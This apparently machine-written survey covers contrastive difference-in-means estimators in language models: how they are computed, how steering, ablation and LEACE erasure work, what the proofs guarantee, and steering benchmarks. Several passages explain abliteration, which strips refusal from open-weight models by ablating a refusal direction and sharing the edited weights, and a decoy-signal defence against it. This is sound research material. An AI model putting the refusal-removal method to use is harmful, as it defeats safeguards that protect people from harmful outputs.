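# Contrastive estimators of behavioural directions in language models, and how they can be misled

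## What a contrastive estimator computes

A contrastive estimator finds a direction inside a language model by comparing how the model processes two sets of text, one that shows or provokes some behaviour and one that does not. The analyst records the model's internal numbers on both sets, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. Researchers use the result to study and adjust behaviours such as truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal (declining harmful requests). Outsiders can also use it to remove refusal from a model whose files they can download, and some defenders have responded by looking for ways to make the estimator give a wrong result.

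### Activations and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers. Each token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers the model learned for it in training. Every layer then adds two lists to it, one from an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The running total, the embedding plus all layer outputs so far, is called the residual stream (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*).

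An activation, written h, is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) lists Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, as having 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so its h is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

A behaviour may correspond to a direction in that space because layers read the stream largely by taking weighted sums of its numbers, and a weighted sum measures how far a point lies along one direction. A concept that sits along a direction is therefore easy for later layers to pick up. This hypothesis has a good deal of support, but a direction can also track something that merely goes along with the behaviour in the texts the analyst chose. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted activations from Meta's LLaMA-2 models for simple statements, such as ones that place a city in a country,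 and the true statements separated visibly from the false ones. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions, so a truth direction computed from the first kind would have got the second kind backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds shared a direction.

### The difference in means

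The simplest contrastive estimator is the difference in means:

d = mean(h | group A) − mean(h | group B)

The contrast set consists of group A, the texts with the behaviour, and group B, the texts without it. For refusal, group A usually contains harmful requests and group B harmless ones. The result d is a vector with as many numbers as h. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that the direction of d is the one along which the two groups' averages differ, and its length is the distance between those averages.

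Often the texts come in matched pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote out each multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer, and recorded the activation at the letter. They then averaged the differences within the pairs. With aᵢ and bᵢ for the two activations of pair i, and n pairs in all,

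(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/n) Σ bᵢ = mean(a) − mean(b)

so the mean of the paired differences is just the difference in means. One could shuffle the partners at random and d would stay the same. The whole benefit of pairing lies in what it does to the contents of the groups: every question appears once on each side, so its subject, length and wording weigh about equally in both averages and mostly cancel. Harmful and harmless requests often have no natural partners, and the calculation works without them. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, subtracts the harmless average from each harmful activation, and the average of what remains is d again.

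According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), the difference approximately isolates the direction of interest when the other components of the activations have similar averages in the two groups, so that they nearly cancel. Computing d does not test whether this condition holds, and any other average difference between the groups also becomes part of d.

The prompts are therefore probably the analyst's most consequential choice. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) reports that the two sets often differ in length, syntax, answer format or framing as well as in the concept, and that d can end up encoding those artefacts. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, found that their activations always separated by whether the answer letter was "A" or "B", whatever the behaviour. If the behaviour-matching answer had been labelled "A" in every pair, d would have been partly a direction for the letter A. *Forecasting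 Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a stricter design that renders the same prompt twice through one shared template, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed.

The analyst also picks a layer, since each layer yields its own d. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted their contrast sets layer by layer, the two groups often overlapped at one layer and separated at the next, so a d computed at too early a layer may capture little of the behaviour.

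The estimate also depends on the token position at which the analyst reads the activation. Chat models wrap each request in a fixed template, and many analysts read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. This does not always work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction for telling test prompts from ordinary use in six models, but in one of them, Nemotron3-49B, the last-token reading was near chance in all but the first few layers and had to be supplemented with an average over all the prompt's tokens. The position where the analyst reads d may also differ from the position where it is later added, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two.

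Normalisation determines whether two experiments are comparable. The length of d varies between behaviours and layers, so Raj rescales all directions within a layer to a common length. Even then, a given strength is not equivalent across layers, because the typical size of the residual stream changes with depth and from model to model. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation's length.

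### Steering and ablation

Once the analyst has d, there are two things to do with it. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations:

h ← h + αd

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it, if d is what the analyst hopes it is. Ablation removes the component of the activation that lies along d:

h ← h − d̂(d̂·h)

Here d̂ is d scaled to length one, and the dot product d̂·h measures how far h lies along it. Steering adds the same vector to every activation. Ablation subtracts each activation's own component along d̂, so the amount removed varies and d̂·h becomes zero. Doubling d or reversing its sign would therefore change the effect of steering but not of ablation.

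A refusal direction is a direction whose ablation makes a model stop declining harmful requests. Ablating refusal is also called abliteration. Arditi and colleagues reported a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models. They also showed that a single edit to the model's weights has the same effect as ablating the direction during use, so a person can share an altered copy that behaves this way for everyone who runs it.

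A toy model with three numbers per activation shows how an imperfect estimate behaves. Let the first axis be refusal and the second be topic, say how much a request has to do with chemistry. The model makes no use of the third axis. Suppose the harmless requests average (0,0,0) and the harmful ones (4,1,0): they trigger refusal, and they also happen to lean towards chemistry. Then

d = (4,1,0) − (0,0,0) = (4,1,0)

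and its length is √17, about 4.12. The cosine between d and the refusal axis, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 4/4.12 = 0.97. The estimate is slightly contaminated by chemistry and otherwise good.

Ablating d from an activation with a pure refusal signal, (4,0,0), leaves about (0.24, −0.94, 0). The refusal coordinate loses 94% of its value (0.97 squared), but the topic coordinate moves from zero to nearly −1, an unintended side effect. Steering has a similar flaw, because adding d once to the harmless average gives (4,1,0), which shifts the activation towards chemistry as well as refusal.

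If the analyst had balanced the topics, the harmful average would have been (4,0,0) and the cosine would have been 1. If the harmful requests had leaned towards chemistry as strongly as towards refusal, at (4,4,0), the cosine would have dropped to 0.71 and ablation would have removed only half of the pure refusal signal. The share removed is the square of the cosine, so contamination weakens an attacker's ablation only slightly when it is moderate but substantially when it is heavy.

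The toy model has labelled axes. In a real model, nobody knows the true refusal axis, if there is a single one, so nobody can compute the equivalent of the 0.97. Analysts can only add or remove d and observe what the model does.

### The rest of the family

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compare the main estimators in one notation. Contrastive activation addition, by Panickssery and colleagues, takes the difference in means over matched pairs and steers with it at every token after the user's prompt. An earlier method by Alexander Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts, which gives a noisier estimate than averaging over hundreds of pairs.

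A second estimator takes the first principal component of the same paired differences, the line along which they vary most, instead of their mean. This is the "reading vector" of *Representation Engineering* (2023). The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the analyst has to fix it afterwards. The recipe in *EasySteer* (2025) flips the vector if the positive examples project less far along it than the negative ones. Im and Li point out that if all pairs differ by exactly the same vector, the differences do not vary, so the principal component does not exist, while the difference in means recovers the vector exactly. This criticism is fair for the version they define, but it applies less to the original recipe for behaviours such as honesty. That recipe reverses the sign of every second difference, so even identical differences vary along the vector they share.

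Whitened differences correct d for the spread inside each group. The analyst multiplies d by the inverse of the within-group covariance Σ, a table of how much the activations vary along each axis and how the axes vary together, and this favours directions where the gap between the groups is large relative to the spread. Sadeghi and Becker write the plain and the whitened versions as one formula,

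w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives back the direction of d, and as λ shrinks the correction grows. Some λ is necessary in practice, because with thousands of dimensions and fewer examples Σ has no inverse. The corrected and uncorrected directions agree when the spread is equal in all directions, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the exact condition, which is that d must be an eigenvector of the within-group spread, a direction that Σ only stretches and does not turn.

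In the toy model, whitening can help or hurt. If topic has variance 9 within both groups and the other axes have variance 1, full whitening turns (4, 1, 0) into (4, 0.11, 0), which nearly removes the chemistry component. If refusal is the axis with variance 9, whitening gives (0.44, 1, 0), and the cosine with the refusal axis falls to 0.41. This second vector still separates the groups better than (4, 1, 0) does, but it is worse for removing refusal.

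A linear probe is a classifier trained, usually by logistic regression, to distinguish the two groups by their activations. Its weights, rather than a difference in averages, serve as the direction. Marks and Tegmark describe how this direction can differ from the concept's direction, using truth as the concept. If a second feature varies independently of truth but its direction is not at a right angle to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference, while the difference in means stays on the truth direction.

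Authors use these names loosely. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* criticizes the frequent use of "difference of means" for methods that use a single pair, or that shift the outputs of individual attention components rather than the residual stream.

### Who wants what from the estimate

A researcher wants d to line up with the behaviour and nothing else. If d also reflects topic, the researcher will misunderstand how the model works, and steering with d will have side effects. The researcher chooses both the prompts and the model, so normally no one is causing these errors deliberately.

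*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) considers attacks on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. The attacker aims to remove refusal while keeping the model capable. They can read the weights, record activations on any prompts and adapt to a known defence, but they have no copy of the model from before the defence and do not retrain it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers according to a judge, which is typically another model. For the attack, d only has to capture enough of refusal, not explain it, so a cosine of 0.97 would do.

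The defender publishes the model first and cannot control what happens next. The aim is for the attacker's d to fail to capture refusal while ordinary users notice no difference. A low attack success rate is not enough to show this, because a model that produces gibberish or refuses every request also scores low. Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, therefore needs its own test. Muhamed and colleagues use XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, along with general tests of knowledge and conversation.

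Some defenders retrain the model so that it still refuses after a direction is removed. Muhamed and colleagues instead target what they call the attacker's "contrastive estimator" by adding a large decoy signal at right angles to the refusal direction. In the toy model, the empty third axis would be a natural place to put this signal.

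## What the mathematics guarantees

Several proofs show that the difference in means is the right calculation for particular jobs, such as hiding a label from linear classifiers or steering a concept that the analyst cannot observe. The proofs are short and worth following step by step, because most practical problems arise when their assumptions fail.

### Equal averages

A linear predictor turns an activation h into a score, β·h + α, where β is a list of weights and α is a constant. When β = 0, the predictor is constant. It gives every activation the same score, so it can only reflect how common each group is. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor if and only if the groups have the same average activation. A loss is a penalty for wrong scores, and the result covers all losses that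 are convex in the score, including those usually used to train classifiers.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that for a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. Under a linear predictor, a group's average score is the score of its average activation. If the groups have equal average activations, they also have equal average scores, and a constant predictor with that score does at least as well as the linear one.

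For the other half, suppose that the averages differ. With two groups and the standard logistic loss, one can start from the best constant predictor and ask how the loss changes as β moves away from zero. The gradient of the loss works out as

−p(1 − p)d

where p is the share of prompts in group A. A small step along d therefore lowers the loss, and the constant predictor was not the best linear one after all. The formula also shows that d is the direction in which the loss first falls fastest.

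In an appendix, Marks and Tegmark apply the theorem to ablation. To remove all linear information about a two-group label, a projection must make the two groups' averages equal. It must therefore send their difference, d, to zero, so if it deletes only one direction, that direction must be d. Ablating any other single direction, such as a probe's weights or a principal component, leaves some linear trace of the label. Marks and Tegmark cite only the half of the theorem which says that equal averages make linear predictors useless. Their conclusion needs the converse, which Belrose and colleagues also prove, so it still holds.

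The guarantee is exact for the data used to compute the averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that it does not automatically extend to new data, where the averages will again differ slightly.

### Classifying is a different job

The direction that erases a label is usually not the one that predicts it best. Take two numbers per activation and let d = (1, 1), with a variance of 1 on the first axis and 9 on the second in both groups. Separability along a direction is the squared gap between the two averages divided by the variance. Along d the gap is 2 and the variance 10, so separability is 4/10 = 0.4. The whitened direction Σ⁻¹d is (1, 1/9), which mostly ignores the noisy second axis. Along it the gap is 10/9 and the variance also 10/9, so separability is 1.11, nearly three times as high. (These figures use the pooled variance, the common variance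 of the two groups. Dividing by the sum of their variances halves both figures and leaves the comparison as it is.)

Ablating the whitened direction instead of d shrinks the difference between the averages from (1, 1) to about (−0.10, 0.88), so 62% of its length survives. A classifier can do little with the remainder because it lies almost entirely on the noisy second axis, and the best separability still available is 0.09. But a later layer that takes its input from that axis still receives 88% of the original difference along it. Whether that matters depends on what the layer does with it, which can't be inferred from the classifier's poor accuracy.

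Probes trained by logistic regression have a similar problem. Marks and Tegmark prove that, for bell-shaped groups with equal spread and unlimited data, logistic regression finds exactly the whitened direction. This gives a reason to expect it to affect a model differently from the difference in means, but does not determine how large the gap will be. They also compared the two methods by shifting activations to make a model treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. With directions computed from statements about cities, the difference in means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two classified statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression scored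 higher when the shift was meant to make the model treat true statements as false.

### The smallest edit that erases

Although d is the only single direction whose removal erases the label, there is some freedom in how much of it to subtract from each activation. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the method that Belrose and colleagues derived from their theorem. For two groups it comes down to

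h ← h − d (w·(h − m))/(w·d)

where w = Σ⁻¹d is the whitened difference and m is the average of all the activations. Ablation is the same formula with d in place of w and zero in place of m. Both edits close the gap between the groups. LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change that any affine edit (a linear map plus a fixed shift) can achieve. It measures how much of the label an activation carries along the whitened direction, where the measurement is least noisy, and then subtracts along the plain one.

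In the two-number example, with equally large groups centred on zero, ablation subtracts d times (0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂) and LEACE subtracts d times (0.9h₁ + 0.1h₂). The average squared change is 5.5 for ablation and 2.3 for LEACE. Most of what ablation removes is noise on the second axis, unrelated to the label.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that ablation and LEACE are the same edit when the activations average zero and have the same variance in every direction, with no correlations. Ablation is then the smallest edit that erases the linear signal, so the standard way of removing a behaviour is, as they describe it, a special case of optimal erasure. Real activations do not meet these conditions, so in practice the result mainly shows that ablation changes more than it has to, although it still erases the linear signal whatever the covariance.

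The excess can be large. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of Meta's LLaMA models, once with LEACE and once with an older method, SAL. For two groups, SAL deletes the same direction as ablation, and it doesn't correct for correlations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Someone who used only SAL would have attributed a good deal of the damage to the loss of part-of-speech information when it came from SAL's effect on other features.

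Gaintseva and colleagues found something similar when they tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At the higher of two strengths, the uncorrected edit cut the model's score on unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 on a ten-point scale, while a version corrected as in LEACE kept it at 8.47. Neither edit changed toxicity much. It started at 0.371 and ended at 0.380 with the uncorrected edit and 0.346 with the corrected one. Their own method, which maps toxicity onto helpfulness without also mapping helpfulness back onto toxicity, lowered it to 0.281.

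LEACE also has a practical weakness. Its edit can lengthen activations, whereas ablation can only shorten them. At some layers of some models, the activations grew until the computation failed, so Belrose and colleagues had to blend in some of the older projection.

A more basic question about using erasure to change behaviour is where the two averages end up once they are equal. In the toy model, harmless requests average (0, 0, 0) and harmful ones (4, 1, 0). With equal numbers of each, LEACE moves both averages to the halfway point, (2, 0.5, 0), while ablation moves both to zero. Zero is the harmless average in this model, so ablation makes harmful requests look harmless. In a real model, zero along d could lie anywhere relative to the two averages. The theorem guarantees that the groups become alike, but it does not determine whether the model then answers everything or refuses everything.

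In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for toxicity, since a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. They therefore look for the smallest affine edit that acts on only one group and moves its average onto the other's. That edit is a shift by the difference in means. This justifies steering with a coefficient of −1, provided that somebody first decides which activations belong to the group. Applying the same shift to every activation moves both averages equally, so the gap between them doesn't change.

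### Steering a concept nobody can observe

Steering without such a decision needs a different argument, and Nora Belrose offered one in a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a research group. Suppose the analyst has labelled prompts as harmful or harmless, but some labels are wrong, or the model relies on a related concept of its own, such as whether a request sounds aggressive. The analyst wants to strengthen the model's concept without knowing its direction. Belrose assumes only that the best linear predictor of the model's concept also predicts the analyst's labels better than any constant does.

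Let β be the unknown weights of that predictor. Then β·d is group A's average score minus group B's. If this difference were zero or negative, then by Jensen's inequality a constant would predict the labels at least as well as the predictor does, which contradicts the assumption. So β·d is positive.

Adding a unit vector u changes the predictor's score by β·u. If u points along d, this change is positive for every β that the assumption allows, and if u points against d, it is negative. Any other u has a component perpendicular to d. A β with a small positive component along d and a large negative component along that perpendicular part makes β·u negative, and the post proves that such a β satisfies the assumption when scaled suitably. The difference in means, d, is therefore the only direction that never pushes the concept the wrong way, and in this sense it is worst-case optimal.

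The post's own proof lets the damage from a badly chosen u grow without limit. That looks too strong, because enormous weights usually predict badly and would then violate the assumption, but the argument needs only the sign of the effect. It shows only that steering along d has a positive effect, which may be arbitrarily small.

In the two-number example, adding a vector other than d can lower a concept's score instead of raising it. Suppose β is proportional to (−0.5, 1), which predicts the labels weakly but better than a constant. Adding d = (1, 1) raises the score by 0.5 units, but adding the whitened direction (1, 1/9), which separates the groups best, lowers it by 0.39.

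The assumption is weak, so the result applies widely, including to unwanted concepts. In the earlier toy model, where the harmful requests lean towards chemistry, the chemistry axis also predicts the labels better than a constant. Belrose's theorem therefore guarantees that steering along d increases chemistry as well as refusal. The direction d has a positive component along every concept that correlates with the labels, which both protects it against mislabelled data and contaminates it with topic.

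### How many prompts the estimate needs

So far the averages have been exact. An analyst has a limited number of prompts, so the computed d is the true difference plus noise. Take 4,096 numbers per activation and assume for the moment that they vary independently, each with variance 1. The average over n prompts then has variance 1/n in each coordinate, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2/n. With 128 prompts per group, the expected squared length of the noise is

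4,096 × 2/128 = 64

so the noise is about 8 units long. In so many dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to any fixed vector. For a true difference of length L, the cosine between the estimate and the truth is therefore about

L/√(L² + 64)

A true difference of length 8 gives a cosine of 0.71, and one of length 24 gives 0.95. Ablation removes a share of the signal equal to the square of the cosine, so the weaker behaviour would lose half of its signal and the stronger one 90%. Raising the weaker behaviour's cosine to 0.95 would take nine times as many prompts, or 1,152 per group.

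Matched pairs reduce the noise because whatever the partners share cancels out. If the partners' activations have a correlation of 0.75, the noise vector is half as long, and the cosine for the weaker behaviour rises from 0.71 to 0.89 with no extra prompts.

Real activations are correlated, and some directions vary far more than others. The expected squared length of the noise is still twice the total variance divided by n, but the noise is concentrated in the directions in which prompts differ most, such as topic or style, and it tilts the estimate towards them. The prompts may not be independent either. A hundred variations on one template contain much less information than a hundred unrelated requests, so the calculation with 128 prompts probably underestimates the noise for many published contrast sets.

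Whitening needs far more data than the plain difference because it requires an estimate of the covariance Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 dimensions. Errors in the directions with little variance matter most, because inverting Σ magnifies them. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples for each concept and 50,000 for the overall covariance. With a few hundred prompts, the plain difference may well be the better estimate, even for classification.

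The analyst can measure sampling error by computing d separately on two random halves of the prompts and taking the cosine between the results. In the independent case with 128 prompts per group, this cosine should be about 0.33 for the weaker behaviour and 0.82 for the stronger. Both values are lower than the accuracy of the full estimate, because each half has fewer prompts and both contain noise. A high cosine shows that more prompts would give roughly the same answer, but it does not rule out a confound. If every harmful prompt leans towards chemistry, the estimates from both halves will be contaminated in the same way.

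### What linear erasure leaves behind

Equal averages rule out only linear prediction of a label. Suppose the harmful requests lie at +5 and −5 along some axis, in equal numbers, and the harmless ones lie near 0. The two groups have the same average, but distance from zero separates them perfectly. The feed-forward networks in a transformer are nonlinear, so they could in principle compute this distance.

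Singh and colleagues also derive an edit that matches the groups' covariances as well as their averages. This would handle this example, but not all others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a label from all nonlinear predictors without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that, under assumptions that include a finite set of possible activations, such an edit can preserve at most the information that the original activations would add for someone who already knew the label.

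Linear erasure can even make a label easier to recover. A second post from EleutherAI shows that, if the analyst knows every label, the smallest edit that equalises the means of two equally large groups moves each group half of d towards the other. But the edit depends on the label, so it leaves its own pattern in the activations. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often recovered the label better than networks trained on the original data. According to the post, this is likely to be less of a problem in a model that has finished training and cannot adapt to the pattern.

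The guarantee also doesn't extend to subgroups, within which even a linear predictor can recover the label. For example, 80% of the harmful requests in a contrast set and 20% of the harmless ones might concern chemistry. If, after ablation, being harmful adds 3 to one coordinate and concerning chemistry subtracts 5, the harmful average is 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 and the harmless average is −0.2 × 5 = −1. The averages are equal, so the label appears erased, but harmful requests are still 3 units higher than harmless ones both among the chemistry requests and among the rest.

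He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If two labels are associated, an edit can equalise the averages for one label both overall and within each class of the other only if it also removes the linear signal for the other label. They tested this on chest X-rays, where the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, the edited data predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did, which would normally count as successful erasure, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their data were image representations, but the proof does not depend on that, and the harmfulness of a prompt is usually associated with its topic.

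Each guarantee covers only one layer. Later layers bring in information from other tokens and can rebuild what an edit removed. When Belrose and colleagues erased a label throughout a model, they fitted the edits in order, each on activations that the earlier edits had already changed. Edits fitted separately on the original model might not have erased the label completely.

### What no theorem covers

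None of these proofs establishes that the model uses d. Earlier work had found that linear probes recover parts of speech best from the early layers of BERT, an older language model from Google. Belrose and colleagues found that erasing this information before layer 8 barely affected BERT's predictions, while erasing it at layer 11 did the most damage. BERT therefore seemed to rely little on the information in the layers where probes recovered it best.

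The proofs also take the labels as given, so if all the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, every guarantee about harmfulness holds equally for length.

Robust averages limit the effect of a few bad samples. An analyst could replace the mean in each coordinate with the median, or with a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22 and a median of 3, and the median would stay at 3 if the last value were a million. With either method, a handful of garbled or mislabelled prompts in a group of 128 does little harm.

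But adding 10 to all five values raises the median, the mean and any trimmed mean by exactly 10. The shift makes no value stand out, so discarding outliers does not remove it. A difference in length or format shared by a whole group is a shift of this kind, and it enters d in full whichever average the analyst uses.

Someone who has altered the model can produce the same effect on purpose. The theorems hold for whatever activations the model produces, so they apply to an altered model as they do to the original. If the alteration adds a large enough decoy signal on every harmful prompt, d can be nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. The estimate would still be a correct difference in means, and comparing estimates from two halves of the prompts would confirm it.

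## Steering experiments: does the direction control the behaviour?

Steering experiments test whether d affects what a model does. Panickssery and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to steer two Llama 2 chat models towards and away from seven behaviours, and measured the change in the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. Later experiments followed this design but varied the estimator, the steering strength and the form of the answers, each of which changes the result a good deal.

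### Which estimator steers best

Im and Li prove that adding the mean of the paired differences to the group B activations brings them closer to their partners in group A, by average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This is a familiar property of averages and doesn't establish how the model will behave, so Im and Li also steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on seven behaviours with four estimators. The mean difference moved the answers most for every behaviour, in both directions. On refusal questions, the average probability of the refusing answer was 87.5% when the mean difference was added and 23.3% when it was subtracted. The corresponding figures were 79.2% and 48.7% for a linear classifier's weights, and 64.5% and 63.0% for the first principal component of the paired differences.

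Much of this gap may come from differences in the vectors' lengths. Im and Li scaled the principal component to length one and the classifier's weights to the spread of the activations along them, but left the difference in means at its natural length. They never multiplied a vector by more than three. They note that the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference in means but was much shorter. Refusal stayed at about the same level whether they added or subtracted the principal component, so that vector hardly pushed the model at all.

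*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) removed this problem by giving nearly all vectors the same length and tuning the steering strength separately for each method and concept. It covers 500 concepts at each of two layers in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of which contain the concept. The benchmark measures detection and steering separately.

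The detection test scores texts by their activations and measures the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the vector steers it towards the concept. Another model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept's presence, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on half the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

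| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means detects concepts as well as any other method, but the test is easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. For steering, it is much less effective than asking the model to include the concept. The linear probe matches the difference in means at detection but steers less than half as well, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark's finding that the two directions can have very different effects. At the later of the two layers in each model, the difference in means detected concepts almost as well as at the earlier one, but its steering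 score was 40 to 50% lower.

The contrast set may have made d less effective for steering. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generated the training texts with the concept, while the model under test generated the ones without it, so d also contains whatever distinguishes the two models' writing. Prompting is also easy here because a response can simply mention many of the concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about inserting topics than about changing a disposition such as sycophancy.

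The result for sparse autoencoders is now disputed. These networks learn, without labels, to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features, sparse autoencoders perform nearly as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 on the benchmark. If that holds up, a well-chosen feature can steer much better than the difference in means did.

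### How much capability steering costs

Wu and colleagues found that every method made the model follow its instructions less well as the steering strength increased. Raj used this trade-off to limit the strength. The experiment covered seven behaviours and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two from Meta and one each from Mistral and Alibaba. Each model was steered both towards and away from each behaviour, giving 56 combinations. For each one, Raj chose the strength that moved the behaviour most while accuracy on three standard tests fell by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then fixed that strength and repeated the measurements on new questions.

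With a limit of 1 point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no steering strength that both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. Of the other 24, only 9 still did both on the new questions. Raj reports this as a survival rate of 37.5%, but it is 16% of all the combinations. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of the 56 succeeded, and with 5 points, 43 did.

The strictest limit probably makes steering look more harmful than it is. A vector passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval stayed within the limit, and two of the tests had only 1,500 questions each. Suppose a harmless vector changed 5% of the answers on one of these tests, for better as often as for worse. The interval would extend about 1.1 points either side of the measured change, and the vector would fail more often than not. Raj acknowledges that statistical uncertainty may explain some of the failures.

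The behavioural effect itself was stable. Across the 109 distinct settings that Raj selected, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on new questions, almost exactly as much as on the questions used to choose the strength. Three controls tested whether any push would have done the same:

- Random vectors of the same length moved the answers by about 0.1 points on average. The real vector beat at least 97.5% of its random counterparts in 105 of the 109 settings.
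- Random vectors strong enough to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as d did moved the answers by about 0.3 points, and d passed the same test in 92 settings.
- Vectors computed from the same pairs with the labels shuffled also averaged close to zero, but d passed in only 79 settings.

The shuffled vectors are a demanding control. Each is a sum of the same paired differences with random signs, so after Raj scaled them up to full length, some probably pointed partly in the direction of d by chance.

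The limit protected performance only on the measure used to set it. At the 3-point setting, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell by 10.2 points. With only 64 arithmetic problems per combination, the drop in accuracy was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations.

The behavioural effect was also weaker on subjects not used to compute the vector. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language technology and tested each on the other subject. In 14 of 16 such tests, the vector shifted the answers as intended. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the vectors kept a median of 46.5% of that effect on the other subject.

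### Letters, meanings and free text

In most of these experiments, the model chooses between labelled answers, so a vector could succeed by favouring a label without affecting the judgement behind it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests this with NormBank, a collection of everyday behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. The experimenters computed d with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, so a vector meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" might just move it from A to C. They then kept d fixed and reassigned the letters. If "expected" is now A, the vector should push the model towards A if it encodes the meaning, but still towards C if it encodes the letter.

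In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering mostly favoured the original letter over the right meaning. The experimenters measured how much steering shifted the difference in log-probability between two answers, then subtracted the shift caused by random vectors of equal length. With the original letter assignment, the remaining shift was 4.63. With the five other assignments, it was between 3.00 and 4.13 towards the original letter, and between −0.97 and 2.18 towards the right meaning.

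The vector still seems to carry some meaning. Even a vector that carried only letters would produce some movement by meaning, because the assignments overlap. If such a vector leaves the uninvolved letter halfway between the other two, the average movement by meaning would be zero when two labels swap letters and about −1.5 when all three labels move. The measured values were 0.02, 0.56 and 2.18 for the three swaps, and −0.33 and −0.97 for the other two assignments, all at or above what letters alone would give.

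The outcome also depends on the model and the data. In a larger version of the NormBank test, which also varied the order of the answers and replaced the letters with other symbols, the answers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 depended more on the meaning than on the label, while those of the other three models depended more on the label. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions labelled bad, ok or good, meaning had the stronger effect under all five reassignments.

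Almost all of the letter effect came from a small part of the vector d, which could not have been learned from a cosine or a length. A component with 15.4% of d's squared length produced 96.3% of the effect, while the component with the remaining 84.6% produced 1.0%.

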